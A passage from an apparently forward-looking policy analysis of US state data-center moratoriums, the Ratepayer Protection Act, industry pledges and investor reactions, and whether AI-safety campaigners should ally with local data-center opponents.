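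| State | Position | Next step or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Governor vetoed a moratorium in April | – |
| New York | One-year pause since July | Governor has promised to prolong it |
| Texas | Pause on grid approvals and state permits since August | Governor-elect wants a wider one; Republicans hold the state Senate |
| Ohio | Governor-elect backs a conditional moratorium | Republicans hold both chambers |
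| Georgia | Governor-elect wants a pause on all new construction | Democrats won a majority on the commission that regulates utilities |
| New Hampshire | Republican governor has proposed a temporary pause | Would be part of the 2027 budget |

Nine states with 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41 percent of the national total, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Texas alone has 88.4 GW. Thomas argues that talk of an end to the AI boom is wrong, because most of these candidates promised to pause construction only until new rules are ready. In Texas, for example, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants legislation that would require union labor and stop developers from using nondisclosure agreements (Bickerton 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

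A one-year pause would also delay less than the 41 percent, since developers wouldn't have started on most of that capacity within the year. If 56.7 GW is under construction and building takes 12 to 18 months, developers start on roughly 38 to 57 GW a year. If the nine states have 41 percent of the starts, a pause in all of them would delay 15 to 23 GW for up to a year, which is still more than the high estimate of capacity lost to cancellations.

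Developers would try to avoid some of this delay. When Arizona announced a three-year pause on new sales tax exemptions for data centers, developers rushed to apply before the deadline. A forecaster should therefore expect construction starts to rise shortly before a pause and fall afterward, and shouldn't read the rise as a sign that the policy failed.

### Who pays for power, and who decides

Congress has so far concentrated on electricity costs. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to Portuondo and Davidson (2026) in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*. But the bill would only direct states to *consider* adopting federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), so a state could decline to adopt them.

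Many states are already moving in that direction through large-load tariffs, which are electricity rates that make very large customers pay for the equipment they need. Analysts cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) thought the bill would mostly reinforce this trend and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterms. The industry still objected to late changes in the text, as reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026).

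State preemption could undo many local victories against data centers, but states have little interest in it. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) contrasts data centers with housing, where state legislators have successfully overridden towns that refuse to build. With data centers, states and towns are both imposing restrictions.

The federal government might override state and local restrictions on data centers. President Trump supports data centers, and Congress limited local zoning powers over cell towers, which were also unpopular, in 1996. In *How Trump can fight data center bans*, Overcash (2026) argues that the president can override state moratoria without a new law. A court would almost certainly have to decide whether that is right. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, described in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump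 executive order* (2025), targets rules on AI itself rather than land use.

A national pause also looks unlikely soon. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one, and Planetizen reported in late November that several incoming House leaders were urging one too. But only 61 of the 393 winners whose positions Data Center Watch examined support a ban or moratorium at any level of government, and Trump could veto a bill that passed. Tougher rules on electricity costs have a much better chance, since most members of both parties favor some regulation.

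### Companies and investors

Companies have responded mostly by promising to pay. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed Trump's pledge to cover the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers require. In July, Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had also signed (Rowe 2026, *WATCH LIVE*). Two days after the midterms, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked policymakers for clear rules.

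The pledge addresses complaints about bills but not those about water, noise or distrust. If bills are the main cause of opposition, protests should decline where companies visibly pay. One could test this by comparing protests in counties where the utility had adopted a large-load tariff before a project was announced with protests in counties where it had not.

The industry also has allies whom residents find more persuasive than executives. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that members of building trades unions often attend council meetings to defend projects that employ them. Their support divides organized labor, since other unions are bargaining for limits on AI at work.

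Campaigns of all kinds spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. This total reflects how useful candidates found the issue rather than how much AI companies spent. Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposes separate AI rules in each state. Its funders include some AI investors and executives, among them OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favors more regulation. The AI industry therefore has no single position on AI rules, even if nearly every company wants more data centers.

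SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, warned investors in its prospectus that governments might restrict or ban some uses of AI if people found it too disruptive, and that unrest could hurt the business. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* treats this as a sign that the threat is real. The warning is weak evidence of how likely the threat is, though, because companies list almost any plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

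Stock prices might be more informative. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on November 5, and *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) links the fall to the expectation of tighter regulation after the election. But most of the results were known by the morning of November 4, so a reaction to the vote alone should have begun a day earlier. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) also mentions worries about financing and returns on AI spending.

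Lenders haven't abandoned contested projects. Developers raised $16 billion for one in Saline Township, Michigan. Comparing interest rates on loans for similar projects in states with and without a pause would be a better measure of investors' fear than whether projects get funded.

### Did the public influence calls to slow down?

On July 28, 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model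 to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The timing is consistent with public opposition playing a part. The letter appeared ten days after the July protests in 142 towns, and Amodei's proposals followed the midterms. Those protests are unlikely to have caused the letter, because gathering 1,100 signatures usually takes longer than ten days, but the surge in opposition since April could have encouraged people to sign.

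The content of the letter and Amodei's plan points to reasons inside the industry. Both concern AI that speeds up its own development, which few residents mention at zoning hearings, and neither would lower electricity bills. A company that fears where its technology is heading also has a reason to ask for rules that bind every company, because it would lose ground to competitors if it slowed down alone. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks instead called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from rivals.

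Public opposition may have affected when Amodei made the proposals more than what they contain. A chief executive who had long wanted a law might reasonably publish a draft just after voters elected a Congress friendlier to regulation. This is a guess, and the timing would also fit a plan written entirely in response to new test results.

Early drafts or internal messages that mentioned protests, polls or the election would be the best evidence of influence. Researchers could ask the people who signed the letter what changed their minds, preferably in an anonymous survey. They could also compare companies. If local opposition drives these calls, executives whose building plans have run into the most trouble should support them earliest and most strongly. If technical concern drives them, support should follow worrying results from the companies' own models.

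### Does slowing construction weaken the United States?

Trump and other supporters of data centers argue that the United States needs them to win an AI race against China. On this view, opposition in a state like Ohio gives China time to catch up, because it can delay American projects but not Chinese ones.

The argument is sound, but its importance depends on the length of the delay. A three-week delay would matter only if the two countries were almost level. A long pause in Texas and eight other states is a more serious concern. Building abroad would reduce the loss to American companies, but it would also put some of their machines under another government's control.

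People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous disagree about whether slowing the American industry would help. Some think it would give everyone more time to make the technology safe. Others fear that less cautious developers would take the lead, or that American companies would neglect safety to stay ahead. Construction data can't resolve this disagreement because the answer depends on how American companies and their competitors would use the extra time.

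### Should safety campaigners join data center opponents?

Opponents of data centers have the numbers and leverage that groups worried about catastrophic risk mostly lack. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing, and companies need permits for the data centers that provide it. Brookings points out that people can hardly stop a company from releasing an AI product, but they can easily organize against a building that needs local approval. A zoning board may therefore be the nearest institution with the power to help campaigners slow AI development.

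The two groups also share some concerns. Sanders supports a moratorium partly because new data centers could be used to develop technology that automates jobs. Humans First cited dangerous AI systems in its call for the July protests. Voters who come to a meeting about water may also listen to someone who talks about AI models.

One argument against an alliance between data center opponents and AI safety campaigners is that a company could meet politicians' conditions for ending a pause and still train a dangerous model. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants data centers to use union labor, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. Meeting those conditions would satisfy most of the coalition but give the safety campaigners nothing they wanted. Some organizers of the July protests don't even support a moratorium. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*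 (Turner Lee and West, 2026) makes a related point about the limits of moratoriums.

An alliance could also make campaigners less credible. Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centers, cites a Congressional Research Service report that found little evidence that data centers had affected electricity rates nationwide by the end of 2024, though they had contributed to higher prices in the mid-Atlantic. If campaigners repeat exaggerated claims about electricity bills, officials may stop trusting them about AI. Campaigners could also lose support among Republicans. Of the members of Congress elected in November, 23 percent of Democrats support a ban or moratorium on data centers, compared with 3 percent of Republicans.

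Campaigners could limit these risks by cooperating on particular demands. A rule requiring developers to disclose who will use a data center and how much computing power it will hold would help residents judge the project and help regulators find the largest training sites. Campaigners could also ask a state to make safety tests a condition of ending its pause, although the state may lack the expertise to judge the results.

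It is still unclear whether anger about data centers helps or hinders AI safety laws. Portuondo and Davidson write that the House vote on electricity costs could set the stage for further action on AI. It could also let members tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. If members of the new Congress who campaigned against data centers vote for safety testing more often than colleagues from the same party and similar districts, that would support the case for an alliance between AI safety campaigners and data center opponents. If they vote the same way as those colleagues, safety campaigners would have less reason to spend time at zoning hearings.
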